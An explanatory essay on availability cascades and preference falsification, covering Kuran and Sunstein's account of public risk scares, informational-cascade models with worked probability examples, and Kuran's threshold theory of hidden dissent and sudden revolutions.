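# Availability cascades and preference falsification in public beliefs about risk

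## The basic ideas: availability, private opinion and public opinion

An availability cascade is a process in which a belief, often about a danger, spreads because people keep repeating it. Suppose someone announces that a chemical is dangerous. The announcement makes the danger easier for other people to call to mind, which makes it seem more likely. Some of them repeat the claim, and each repetition makes it a little harder to disagree openly. Preference falsification is expressing a preference in public that differs from the one a person holds in private, because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined the two ideas in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) to explain why Americans demanded expensive protection from some minor hazards while taking little notice of much larger ones. They argued that a wave of alarm usually includes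 some people who have come to believe the alarm and others who only act as if they had.

In an availability cascade, some people's alarm frightens others, whose reactions frighten still more. Kuran and Sunstein exclude cases in which people become alarmed independently, as when millions watch the same report of a plane crash and each concludes alone that flying is dangerous. A poll taken a week later might show the same result in both cases, and much of the argument over particular scares is about which one happened.

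### How easily a danger comes to mind

People rarely have statistics to hand when they judge how likely something is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people instead judge by how easily examples come to mind. They called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. Someone estimating the divorce rate in their town, for example, might think of the couples they know and notice how easily divorced ones come to mind. They don't have to finish the search, because a sense of how easy it would be is enough.

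The shortcut usually works fairly well because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. For example, most people think more words begin with K than have K as the third letter, because words that begin with K come to mind more easily. In a typical English text, about twice as many words have K in third place.

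Publicity is the obvious factor that distorts how people judge risks. Kuran and Sunstein contrast Americans' fear of industrial waste dumps with their indifference to deer. In 1996, by the figures they cite, cars in the United States hit deer 500,000 times, and 100 people died. The news media seldom mentioned these accidents but reported on waste dumps constantly. Deer also had a benign image, helped by the film *Bambi*. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (the federal pollution regulator) found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among all environmental problems, above pesticides, radioactive waste and the thinning of the ozone layer. A later analysis, which Kuran and Sunstein quote with approval, put the health risk from such sites at almost nothing compared with more ordinary dangers.

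This example illustrates the idea but does not test it. It does not compare people who saw a lot of coverage with people who saw little, and dumps and deer differ in more than publicity. A company buried the waste, and a family living beside a dump can do very little about it, whereas a driver can slow down at dusk. Kuran and Sunstein list human origin and lack of personal control among the features that make people less willing to accept a risk of a given size. So a person could know both death counts exactly and still mind the dump more.

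### What people think and what they say

Kuran and Sunstein divide a person's attitude to a risk (a probability of death or illness) into three parts. A *risk judgement* is a view of how large the danger is. A *risk preference* is a ranking of dangers by how tolerable they are. A *policy preference* is a ranking of the things a government might do about them. Someone who comes to think a dump is more dangerous will, other things equal, want more money spent on cleaning it up. Someone who has become less tolerant of industrial pollution will also want more spent, even if their estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Support for a clean-up is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous its supporters think the dump is.

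Each of the three has a private version and a public one. "Public" here means visible to others, not widely shared. Suppose an official reads the scientific reports on a chemical spill and becomes convinced that residents' worries are unjustified. As long as he keeps this to himself, it has no effect on the alarmed residents, who can respond only to what he says. To avoid a reputation for callousness or the trouble of defending an unpopular position, he may make speeches full of concern about a spill he thinks is harmless.

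Kuran uses *public opinion* for the distribution of preferences that people express when others can see who is speaking, and *private opinion* for the distribution of preferences they actually hold. Everyday usage does not distinguish the two, and many polls do little to separate them. A show of hands in a town hall measures public opinion in Kuran's sense, while a secret ballot on the same question comes much closer to measuring private opinion.

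A person can also have more than one public opinion. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and then plays it up to reporters eager for a story. Her private opinion may differ from both statements.

### Falsification and its neighbours

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran defines a private preference as the one a person would express in the absence of social pressure. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* reproduces the passage. Preference falsification is the choice of a public preference that differs from the private one. No one can observe private preferences directly, because nobody speaks in the absence of all pressure. Researchers who want to measure falsification therefore have to approximate the absence of pressure, usually with some form of anonymity.

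*Knowledge falsification* is the corresponding term for misrepresenting what one knows or believes to be true, including how large one thinks a risk is. Kuran and Sunstein use the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where residents living beside an old chemical dump became the centre of a national scare in the late 1970s. An official who endorses reports of grave danger there, while knowing of data that make the reports suspect, falsifies knowledge. If he also applauds a plan to move the residents out that he privately thinks is ludicrous, he falsifies a preference. The two tend to occur together, since it is hard to argue convincingly for an evacuation without claiming that the residents are in danger.

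Preference falsification varies in degree. In an extreme case, a scientist who is sure that a chemical on apples is safe calls it a threat to children and supports a ban. Much more often, presumably, people keep a doubt about a report to themselves or describe mild concern as dread. They can also understate their fear by describing dread as mild concern.

Silence is a borderline case of preference falsification. In *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), an episode of the radio programme and podcast Hidden Brain, Kuran described preference falsification as broader than self-censorship, because it can involve speaking up for the side one privately opposes. But the 1999 article counts the suppression of doubt as a weak form of falsification. Both silence and pretended agreement remove a dissenter's voice from her own side, but pretended agreement also adds one to the other side.

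Preference falsification differs from ordinary lying for gain in the kind of pressure behind it. A used-car dealer who hides a fault lies about the car in order to sell it, whereas a person who falsifies a preference misrepresents himself because of how an audience would treat someone with his real opinion. The distinction is less clear when approval also brings personal gain. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a woman who believes that a dump is dangerous but pretends to be untroubled, because a prominent columnist who dismisses the fears could damage her career.

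Politeness and preference falsification overlap. A guest who thanks the host for a lovely evening after a dull one has, strictly speaking, falsified a preference, and Kuran uses such cases as examples. Tact that leaves no false impression, such as a gentle choice of words, does not qualify. The stakes are usually trivial, but Kuran points out on Hidden Brain that even then the host learns the wrong lesson and arranges the same evening again.

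A sincere change of mind is hard to distinguish from preference falsification because the two look the same from outside. A woman who used to call the local dump harmless might now call it deadly because she read something that convinced her, in which case her private opinion changed along with her public one. She might also have grown tired of her neighbours' disapproval and changed only what she says in public.

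Kuran and Sunstein do not use these terms to assign blame. By "falsification" they mean only a difference between what people convey in public and what they hold or say in private, though Kuran does call it a form of lying. Society often gains from it. An ignorant person in a meeting of well-trained professionals may help everyone by going along with them, and a sadist who hides his tastes certainly does. Kuran and Sunstein also describe a man who ignores a charity's appeal at home but gives when someone asks him in company. He may wish he behaved at home as he does in front of others. This complicates the theory, because the private preference is no longer obviously the "true" one.

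Unlike falsification, which is something an individual does, *pluralistic ignorance* is a state of a group in which most members privately hold a view and wrongly think that most of the others do not. Kuran gives an example on Hidden Brain, though he does not use the term there. A group of friends watches a film that few or none of them want to see, because each believes that the others want to see it and says yes to seem co-operative.

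People can also hide their views while knowing fairly well what others think. Kuran recalls an economics department that was under pressure to hire more women. Most members were willing, but many worried that restricting the search to women in advance would sacrifice quality. They said so in private conversations, but nobody raised the objection when the department met. These doubts were quite common in private, so many people in the room probably knew that others shared them. They probably kept quiet because they didn't want to be the one to speak up. Telling the friends what the others really think would end the film evening at once, but a similar disclosure might have changed little in the department.

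### Two reasons to repeat what others say

Most people who voice a view about a hazard have not investigated it. Kuran and Sunstein give two reasons why they still come to repeat what others say. The first is that others may know more. Few residents can interpret a water sample, so someone who hears that three friends think the water is dangerous has some reason to think so too. An *informational cascade* occurs when people adopt a belief for this reason one after another, setting aside any evidence of their own.

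The second reason is that someone who disagrees may lose others' approval. People want their neighbours, employers or voters to think well of them, and sometimes they just want to be left alone. If nearly everyone calls a place deadly, a sceptic has to justify himself at length. When people speak up for these reasons, each adding to the pressure on the next, the result is a *reputational cascade*. Kuran and Sunstein don't consider either motive irrational, and they think the two ordinarily operate together and reinforce each other. For instance, someone may become sincerely alarmed after listening to people who were only pretending to be.

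If people adopt others' alarm about a risk because they trust their judgment, their private opinions change, and they should express about as much alarm in an anonymous survey as at a public meeting. If they go along to avoid censure, they should express less alarm in the survey. A gap between the two is therefore evidence of social pressure. The absence of a gap is much less informative, because it fits both a purely informational cascade and a population in which everyone reacted separately to the same news.

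### Where the ideas came from

The availability heuristic came out of psychology. The 1973 paper reported ten studies of how people judge frequency and probability. The following year, Tversky and Kahneman presented availability in the journal *Science* as one of three heuristics, along with representativeness (judging by resemblance) and anchoring (staying too close to a starting number). In a later note on that article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, they described all three as economical and usually effective, though they lead to predictable errors (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983).

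The idea of preference falsification came out of the study of politics. Kuran introduced the term in a 1987 article about voters. In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, he published "Sparks and Prairie Fires", which used the idea to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. He applied the theory to Eastern Europe in "Now Out of Never" (1991) and set it out at length in the 1995 book, with case studies of communism, the Indian caste system and racial policy in the United States. The book makes a compelling case that people often misrepresent their preferences under real or imagined pressure, according to *The ever-shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory* (1998), a review in the journal *Critical Review*.

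By 1999 researchers had applied the availability heuristic to public fears about risk, and economists had built models of informational cascades. Kuran and Sunstein thought the psychological research still lacked an account of how people influence each other. They pointed out that in a typical laboratory experiment on risk, the experimenters control all the information and keep the subjects from talking, so any example a subject thinks of comes from the subject's own memory or from the experimenters. Outside the laboratory, people get most of their examples from each other, and according to Kuran, some of the people who pass them on do not believe what they are saying.

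## How a wave of alarm builds: the theory

An availability cascade is a loop. What people say in public about a danger influences what listeners privately think and what they feel able to say. When those listeners speak, their statements influence others in the same way. According to Kuran and Sunstein, a striking event such as a plane crash or a chemical spill usually starts the loop.

The loop can work with as few as four people. Two of them say that Love Canal is dangerously contaminated. A third has doubts but agrees out loud because he does not want people to think him stupid or callous. The fourth hears all three express alarm and becomes sincerely alarmed herself. She would have felt safe if the third had voiced his doubts, but she takes his statement as information about the danger, not knowing that he made it to protect his reputation.

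### Which events catch on

A striking event can start a cascade only if some people are ready to believe the claim when they first hear it. Kuran and Sunstein think that Americans in the late twentieth century were far more receptive to the claim that nuclear power was dangerous than to the claim that sugar was, because anyone could see how inconvenient it would be to give up sugar. They add that the press reported widely on the risks of X-rays and driving, but people changed their behaviour very little because they knew what they would lose. News coverage has more influence on what people demand when it is less obvious what they would lose by removing a danger.

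How much people already know also matters, because a resident who can interpret a soil test has less reason to rely on her neighbours. Kuran and Sunstein therefore treat a lack of reliable personal information as the main precondition for a mistaken informational cascade.

### Learning from what others say

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that rational people can all end up making the same choice based on very little evidence. In their model, people adopt or reject a behaviour one after another, but the reasoning works equally well for people who call a waste dump dangerous or harmless.

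Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Each resident has one private clue, such as an odd smell or a clean well, and each clue is right two times in three. Economists call such a clue a private signal. The residents speak one at a time, each saying either "dangerous" or "harmless". Everyone hears the earlier statements but not the clues behind them. Nobody cares about reputation, and a resident whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by her own clue.

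The first resident says what her clue suggests. If the second resident's clue agrees with hers, he says the same thing. If it conflicts, the two clues cancel out and he goes by his own. So anyone listening can work out both clues from what they say.

Now suppose that both of them said "dangerous". Each alarming clue doubles the odds of danger, so the odds are now 4 to 1. The third resident has a reassuring clue, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. Danger is still more likely, so she reasonably says "dangerous" as well. But she would have said the same thing with either clue, so the fourth resident learns nothing from her statement. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in, so a thousand residents could call the dump dangerous on the basis of two clues.

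They could easily be wrong. If the dump is actually harmless, the first two clues are both wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and both right four times in nine. In the other four cases they conflict and cancel out, and the third resident starts again from even odds. With each pair of clues, a mistaken cascade is therefore a quarter as likely to start as a correct one, so its overall probability is 1/5. A cascade of one kind or the other usually starts quickly, and the chance that none has started after ten speakers is less than 2 percent.

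The figure of 1/5 depends on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a person with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, which raises the probability of a mistaken cascade to 2/7. The second resident's agreement is then weaker evidence, because it might have come from a coin toss, but it is still enough to start a cascade.

The accuracy of the clues matters much more. A mistaken cascade happens about 1 percent of the time when each clue has a 90 percent chance of being right, and about 40 percent of the time when that chance falls to 55 percent.

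The residents hear each other's conclusions but not the evidence for them. If a hundred residents wrote down their clues and somebody counted them, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the later research, draws the same contrast between groups whose members can see each other's evidence, which eventually settle on the right answer, and groups whose members can see only each other's choices. The review also describes patients waiting for a transplant who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

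Cascades of this kind are also fragile. Everyone in the line can work out that only the first two statements carried information, so the odds implied by the public statements stay at 4 to 1 however many people join. If the town then publishes a reassuring test that is no more accurate than one resident's clue, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and the next resident with a reassuring clue will follow that clue and say "harmless".

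Kuran and Sunstein describe a less fragile process, in which a claim seems more valid as more people appear to believe it. The careful residents in the model would not reason this way, because they know that later speakers were only following earlier ones, but real people may not keep track of this. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, and Kuran and Sunstein cite psychological experiments in which people rated a statement as truer simply because they had met it before. The availability heuristic could therefore make people nearly certain on the basis of the same two clues.

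### Speaking up to stay in favour

A purely reputational cascade can build without anyone changing their mind. Kuran and Sunstein imagine ambitious journalists and politicians using a waste spill to denounce the industry responsible. The first people to notice the denunciations see a chance to look virtuous and join in. As the criticism grows louder, it reaches others, who join in to protect their reputations. It stops growing when it has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation to take part.

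Kuran and Sunstein compare approval to a subsidy on voicing an opinion and disapproval to a tax. The size of the subsidy or tax depends on who is listening and how strongly they feel. A senior official's opinion usually exerts more pressure than a clerk's, because the official has more favours to grant or withhold. Strong feelings can also make up for small numbers. Five people who insist that throwing away aluminium cans is a horrible crime against future generations may exert more pressure than fifty people who mildly favour recycling.

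People who privately doubt a danger can add to the pressure. A New Yorker who knows that the evidence of danger is weak might hint that an official who urges calm should lose his job, to look serious about the environment. The next person with doubts then has one more reason to stay silent.

Some people adjust their statements before they face any pressure. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may express concern anyway, in case the public later decides that it was serious and remembers her as weak on the environment. Kuran and Sunstein call this *reputational insurance*. In taking it out, she gives up the chance to become known as one of the first people to assess the spill correctly. Such insurance could matter a lot at the beginning of a cascade, when a few statements have the most influence and an official's presumably counts for more than a neighbour's.

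### Why people have to differ

Kuran and Sunstein make differences between people a precondition of any cascade, because in a cascade one person's reaction sets off another's. If everyone were equally sensitive to disapproval and equally aware of it, they would all change what they said at the first hint of pressure. People who had the same information and weighed it in the same way would likewise all change their minds together when the news came.

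People differ in how much evidence of illness they need before they worry, how closely they follow the news, and how much experience they have of holding an unpopular opinion. The most responsive people react first, and their reactions influence others who would not have reacted to the news alone.

Too much difference between residents hinders the spread of alarm. If they begin with assumptions so different that each considers the others' judgement irrelevant, one resident's fear gives the others no reason to be afraid.

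### When some of the alarm is feigned

Kuran and Sunstein give no figures for how much insincerity distorts what listeners learn, but a small change to the dump example produces some. Suppose three residents talk to different reporters on the same morning, so none of them is copying the others, and all three say the dump is dangerous.

If residents are always sincere, only those with an alarming clue express alarm. They make up two-thirds of residents if the dump is dangerous and one-third if it is harmless. The ratio of these two figures, called the likelihood ratio, is 2, so each alarmed statement doubles the odds of danger. Three of them raise the odds from even to 8 to 1.

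Now suppose that half of the residents with a reassuring clue pretend to be alarmed. If the dump is dangerous, two-thirds of residents are sincerely alarmed and half of the remaining third pretend to be, so five-sixths sound alarmed. If it is harmless, one-third are sincerely alarmed and half of the remaining two-thirds pretend to be, so two-thirds sound alarmed. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and three alarmed statements now justify odds of only about 2 to 1 (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25). A listener who thinks the speakers are sincere will still reach odds of 8 to 1, so she will be 89 percent sure that the dump is dangerous when she should be 66 percent sure.

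The error grows with the number of speakers and the share of people who pretend to be alarmed. The table gives the odds of danger a listener should accept after hearing only alarmed statements from people who did not copy each other.

| Number of alarmed speakers | Everyone is sincere | Half of those with a reassuring clue pretend | Nine in ten of those with a reassuring clue pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
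| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

Someone who knew how common pretence was could correct for it. If half of those with a reassuring clue pretend to be alarmed, she should set aside her own reassuring clue only after four alarmed statements in a row, rather than the two that are enough when everyone is sincere. Kuran and Sunstein doubt that people correct for pretence enough. Body language gives some of it away, but they think a listener can realise that people are exaggerating and still discount what they say too little.

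Pretence also makes false alarms more likely to start. If the dump is harmless and everyone is sincere, the first two speakers both sound alarmed one time in nine. If half of those with a reassuring clue pretend to be alarmed, this rises to four times in nine.

On the other hand, open disagreement becomes stronger evidence. Nobody in this example pretends to be calm, so anyone who calls the dump harmless must have a reassuring clue. One such statement halves the odds that the dump is dangerous, which cancels out almost exactly three alarmed statements.

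A fixed share of pretenders is a simplification. In a reputational cascade, the pressure to voice alarm rises as more people speak, so the share of pretenders should rise too, and each new alarmed statement should be weaker evidence than the one before. Listeners who go by the number of alarmed people will still grow more confident with each statement.

### How doubt disappears

As alarming claims become easier to find, reassuring ones become scarcer. Kuran and Sunstein call this growing scarcity an *unavailability cascade*, and they think it accompanies every availability cascade. They describe a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. She can share her doubts with sceptical neighbours and read editorials that agree with her. Over the following weeks she meets fewer sceptics and finds fewer articles urging caution about the alarming claims, and she starts to wonder whether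 she has missed something obvious to everyone else. Eventually she joins in, which leaves the remaining sceptics with one ally fewer.

If people hide their doubts for long enough, the doubts disappear, because people who form their opinions from public discussion never come across the objections and so do not think of them. Kuran had earlier described this as a change from the unthinkable to the unthought.

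Cascades end, partly because some people learn about the danger for themselves, for example by accidentally drinking the water and staying healthy. Pretending can also start to harm people, as when the government orders them to leave homes they privately think are safe. The process stops when nobody would gain by changing what they say in public, a state Kuran and Sunstein call an *expressive equilibrium*. It can last after scientists have discredited the original evidence, because anyone who speaks up alone will become unpopular and probably change nothing. But it can also end suddenly if a small shock brings hidden doubts into the open.

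### People who start cascades, and groups that resist them

Kuran and Sunstein use the term *availability entrepreneurs* for people who understand this process and try to set it off. They publicise selected events and compare them with past disasters, as when a campaigner calls a chemical spill "a new Love Canal". They may work for a charity, a company or a government, and their motives may be selfish or altruistic.

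One common method is to give journalists carefully chosen information. American news media usually run stories at Christmas suggesting that the risk of suicide is especially high during the holidays. Kuran and Sunstein report that the suicide rate between Thanksgiving and New Year is not unusually high, and in some years is slightly below normal. They trace the stories partly to reporters who do not check their facts and partly to suicide hotlines, which find it easier to raise money at the end of the tax year. They do not think the hotlines are cynical. Publicity about suicide can lead to more suicides, but the money it raises may save more lives than are lost.

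Many availability entrepreneurs sincerely believe what they say. An activist whose friends all oppose nuclear power hears about its dangers constantly, so the availability heuristic affects her as much as it does her audience. Kuran and Sunstein also argue that the weaker side in a political contest can win if it times its campaign well and starts a cascade. Afterwards the winners will seem to have been much stronger all along, even if nobody would have predicted their victory.

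Entrepreneurs cannot reach everyone, because people trust different sources. If the chemical manufacturers' association says that a dump is safe, many listeners will suspect a cover-up and become more worried. An environmental group's warning will likewise backfire with people who think such groups invent scares. A *local cascade* spreads through one subgroup, such as the residents of a region or a circle of activists, but not the rest of society. One group might come to agree that global warming is a fraud, and another that all pesticides are deadly.

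These two groups would appear in a national poll as disagreement, even though each might be highly conformist. Disapproval from outside may do little to reduce that conformity because, as Kuran and Sunstein point out, some people welcome general disapproval if it earns them admiration, or even a leading role, in a dissident group. A small group that resists a national scare may be closer to the truth than the wider society.

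### How the same process hides a grave danger

The same mechanism can also make people worry too little. If the social penalty falls on those who express concern, people will understate their fears, and listeners will take the apparent calm as evidence of safety. Kuran and Sunstein say the resulting errors can account for large numbers of premature deaths.

The dump example also works in this direction. Suppose now that half of the residents with an alarming clue pretend to be calm and that nobody pretends to be alarmed. A listener who hears three calm statements and one alarmed one, and takes them all as sincere, will put the odds at 4 to 1 that the dump is harmless. But each calm statement is weak evidence, since it may come from someone who is privately worried, while the alarmed statement has its full weight, so the correct odds are almost exactly even.

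Kuran and Sunstein sketch how this might happen with global warming. If the problem is serious but people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic, those who privately agree will keep quiet or play the problem down, and it will take longer for enough people to speak out to force action. Similarly, if people respond with contempt to women who report rape, fewer women will report it. Rape will then seem rarer than it is, which makes the next victim even less willing to come forward. An availability entrepreneur who breaks such a silence does a public service, even if her methods are manipulative.

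The two motives can also conflict. The woman in the dump example is afraid because her neighbours are alarmed, but she hides her fear because a powerful columnist could hurt her standing. Another resident who believes the same neighbours may say so openly, which advances the cascade, while her pretended calm slows it down. If enough people are in her position, Kuran and Sunstein note, most of society may dismiss a grave risk.

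It isn't always clear which way a person's insincerity pushes the debate. The graduate student gives two accounts of a toxic spill, and their effect depends on which one people hear. Her advisers may conclude that younger scientists share their doubts, while newspaper readers may conclude that scientists are frightened.

### Telling a cascade from separate reactions

Exaggerated fear is not evidence of a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein do not count it as a cascade when viewers independently become afraid of flying after seeing the same crash report, even though their combined fear may be strong enough to change the law.

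To tell a cascade from separate reactions, researchers need to know whether people would have been just as alarmed if they had seen the report of the event but not each other's reactions. Nobody can observe this directly, so they have to look for indirect evidence. In the 1992 model of informational cascades, what people say stops depending on what they know for themselves, so residents with clean wells should sound as worried as residents with contaminated ones. If people were reacting separately, residents with clean wells should sound calmer.

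Comparing similar places may also help distinguish a cascade from people reacting separately to the same facts. A few early speakers can decide the outcome of a cascade, so two towns with equally contaminated soil could end up with very different opinions. If people react separately, the towns should usually end up with similar opinions.

Timing is a weaker guide to whether people are in a cascade or reacting independently. Kuran and Sunstein expect people in a cascade to change their minds at different times, and people acting independently to change theirs all at once. But people hear the news at different times, so independent reactions can also look gradual. A cascade can also be very fast, as Kuran and Sunstein believe happened after the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996.

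News coverage blurs the distinction further. Suppose editors run more stories about a danger because their readers are worried about it. Someone who reads the stories alone has no contact with the other readers, but their fear still affects her by increasing the number of stories she sees. Under the theory, this is a cascade, although a survey of her conversations would find no sign of one.

### What the theory leaves open

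Kuran and Sunstein argue that beliefs about a risk have *multiple equilibria*, meaning that the same evidence can support several different stable patterns of belief. Early reports can influence which pattern forms, because people who sound the alarm look foolish if the reports describe a minor spill, and people who urge calm look heartless if the reports describe a disaster. Kuran and Sunstein use this to explain why France accepted nuclear power while Americans feared it. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not test it against others, such as differences in energy supply or in trust in the government.

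Because early accidents of timing matter so much, the theory is of little help in predicting which risks will cause alarm. Kuran and Sunstein concede that small events can make a huge difference and cannot always be identified, even afterwards. They also concede that repetition sometimes fails to change behaviour. In the early 1980s, when AIDS began to spread, American media were full of warnings about unprotected sex between men, yet in the late 1980s a significant share of gay men still took potentially fatal risks. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this to other influences, including sexual desire and the norms of particular groups, and say they cannot determine exactly why such exceptions are larger in some cases than in others.

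The theory is difficult to refute by looking at outcomes because it allows for alarm, calm and exceptions to both. A cascade can explain panic over a trivial risk, and an unavailability cascade can explain a lack of concern about a serious one. Its predictions about the process are firmer. People should respond to what others say as well as to the facts, and where there is social pressure, they should say different things in public and in private.

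## How hidden dissent builds and surfaces: the theory

Kuran developed his theory of hidden dissent to explain political revolutions, about ten years before he and Sunstein applied it to public fears. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) asked why the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in early 1917 and Iran in 1978–79 surprised even people with good information and a lot to lose. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran argued that many Iranians had turned against the Shah without saying so, and nobody could count them.

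### What a person weighs before speaking out

Someone deciding whether to oppose a government openly could consider three things: whether she wants it to fall, how people will treat her if she speaks, and how much she dislikes pretending. Kuran leaves out the first because one voice among millions has almost no influence on whether a government falls, so she has no reason to speak for the sake of the result. Economists call this the paradox of revolution, because it seems to imply that nobody would ever join one. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) traces the paradox to the economists Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock and reviews fifty years of attempts to solve it.

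What a person says in public then depends on reputation and integrity. Each side rewards its supporters with company, approval and a sense of importance, and Kuran assumes that these rewards grow as the side gets bigger. People also dislike saying what they don't believe, and they dislike it more the further it is from what they think. Together these two motives give each person a *threshold*, the share of others who must already be speaking out before she will.

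A simple scoring system illustrates when a person will dissent openly. Each person's private opinion lies on a scale from 0 (wholly for the government) to 100 (wholly for the opposition). A person who publicly sides with either camp earns one point for every percent of the population already in it, plus 100 points for honesty, minus one for every step between their private opinion and that camp's end of the scale. A woman at 80 therefore gets 80 honesty points for siding with the opposition and 20 for siding with the government. When 10 percent of people openly oppose the government, she would earn 90 points (10 + 80) in the opposition and 110 (90 + 20) in the government's camp, so she publicly sides with the government. At 20 percent the totals are equal, and if we assume that people speak out when the totals are equal, her threshold is 20 percent.

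Under this scoring, a person's threshold is 100 minus her position on the scale, so the people who most dislike the government are the first to oppose it publicly. If honesty counted double, the woman at 80 would speak out even if no one else did. If honesty counted for nothing, everyone would have a threshold of 50 and would change sides together, whatever they privately thought. Tullock's theory of revolution left honesty out. Kuran objects that the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once, and that some held out at great risk even after he had fallen.

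A government can raise thresholds by making dissent dangerous. If loyalty also earns 30 points for safety, the woman's threshold rises from 20 to 35. If the police then relax, her threshold and most other people's drop back by 15 points on the same day. Kuran thinks something similar happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials to forestall American criticism of his human rights record.

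The idea of a threshold came from the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), who defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that person would have to see join first. "Instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot even if nobody else does. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. The instigator starts, the person who needs to see one rioter joins, then the person who needs to see two, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the person who needs to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the riot ends with a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical. Kuran built on this by deriving thresholds from the conflict between what people think and what they can safely say.

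### A society of ten people

Kuran's article on the East European revolutions, *Now out of Never*, uses an example with ten people. The first row of the table gives their thresholds, the next two rows each contain a small change, and the last describes a different society for comparison.

| Society | Thresholds of the ten people (percent) | Open dissent settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 percent |
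| Second person falls to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90 percent |
| Second person falls to 10, but third is at 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20 percent |
| Most people at 20 | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 100 | 10 percent |

At first, only the first person opposes the government, which she does whatever anyone else does, so open dissent is at 10 percent. Everyone else will join only if dissent is at least 20 percent, so nobody does. Suppose the second person then has a humiliating encounter with an official, and her threshold falls to 10 percent. She joins, which raises dissent to 20 percent. That is enough for the third person to join, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until only the tenth person still supports the government.

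If the third person had needed 30 percent, the second would still have joined, but nobody would have followed her. An outside observer would see one extra dissenter in that society and a revolution in the other, even though the two had looked the same the day before.

The last row shows that average discontent is a poor guide to how far dissent will spread. The average threshold there is 30, compared with 46 in the society where dissent reached 90 percent, so its members are on average readier to rebel. But dissent stalls because everyone is waiting for someone else to become the second dissenter.

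A rumour can spread open dissent without changing anyone's threshold. If the people at the starting point came to believe that two of the ten were already dissenting, the second and third would speak out, and their example would lead the rest to do the same.

Under this scoring system, people with thresholds below 50 privately prefer the opposition, and those above 50 privately prefer the government. At first, half of the ten favour the opposition but only one says so. Once dissent reaches 90 percent, three of the nine open dissenters (those at 60, 70 and 80) privately prefer the government they have helped bring down.

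### Years of change with nothing to see

Discontent could lower the sixth person's threshold from 50 to 30 without anyone noticing, because she would still need more people to dissent openly than currently do. Kuran's 1989 model shows the same thing for a whole population, using three situations in which open opposition is zero. In the first, too few people privately want change for any event to start a revolution. In the second, private opinion has moved towards the opposition, so if more than half the population seemed to be against the government, open opposition would grow until it settled at 80 percent. In the third, the opposition has also become better at rewarding its supporters, and everyone would join it if it seemed to have more than a fifth of the population.

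Kuran compares these situations by what he calls their *revolutionary potential*. He takes the swing that could happen, subtracts the jump in the opposition's apparent size needed to start it, and divides by the largest possible swing. The potential is 0 in the first situation, 0.3 in the second (0.8 − 0.5) and 0.8 in the third (1 − 0.2).

In this version of the theory, private discontent cannot start a revolution by itself. Something must also change the rewards for loyalty or people's estimate of how many others are ready to speak out. Until then, even if a fifth of the population wholeheartedly backs the opposition, nobody wants to speak first, because the rewards for loyalty are too great. In Petrograd, the Russian capital, that change came about partly through luck. On 23 February 1917, people queuing for food, 20,000 workers locked out of a factory, hundreds of off-duty soldiers and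 women marching for Women's Day were all in the streets at once. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and the units of new recruits that had replaced them fell apart when they met the crowds. The monarchy fell within four days.

Leaders can also expose hidden discontent on purpose. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that almost everyone was against him, and told his followers not to attack the soldiers, who he said sympathised with the crowd. Khomeini's role was much like that of an availability entrepreneur. According to Kuran, such a leader needs to know only that a great many people are unhappy, not how many.

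### Why the outcome surprises people and then looks obvious

People who hide their opinions mislead each other as well as the government. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see the revolution. Three days before the Tsar fell that year, the British ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious." Both men could see how many people dissented openly, but not how many more would do so if enough others did.

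After a revolution, people who joined late have good reason to claim that they always opposed the old government, so later accounts make the earlier discontent look larger and more open than it was. Kuran thinks this also helps explain why revolutionary governments persecute their own supporters. Leaders who have just seen a government lose its support know that some of their own followers would desert them just as quickly.

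Historians can also make a revolution look more predictable than it was. Because of the availability heuristic, signs that pointed to the revolution are easier to recall afterward than signs that pointed the other way. Kuran's example is Marxist historians who cite the strikes before 1917 but overlook that there were far fewer strikes in the decade before the revolution than in the decade before that. People also expect a great event to have a great cause, so a run of coincidences seems an inadequate explanation. Psychologists have found that people who know an outcome overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand, and that training reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

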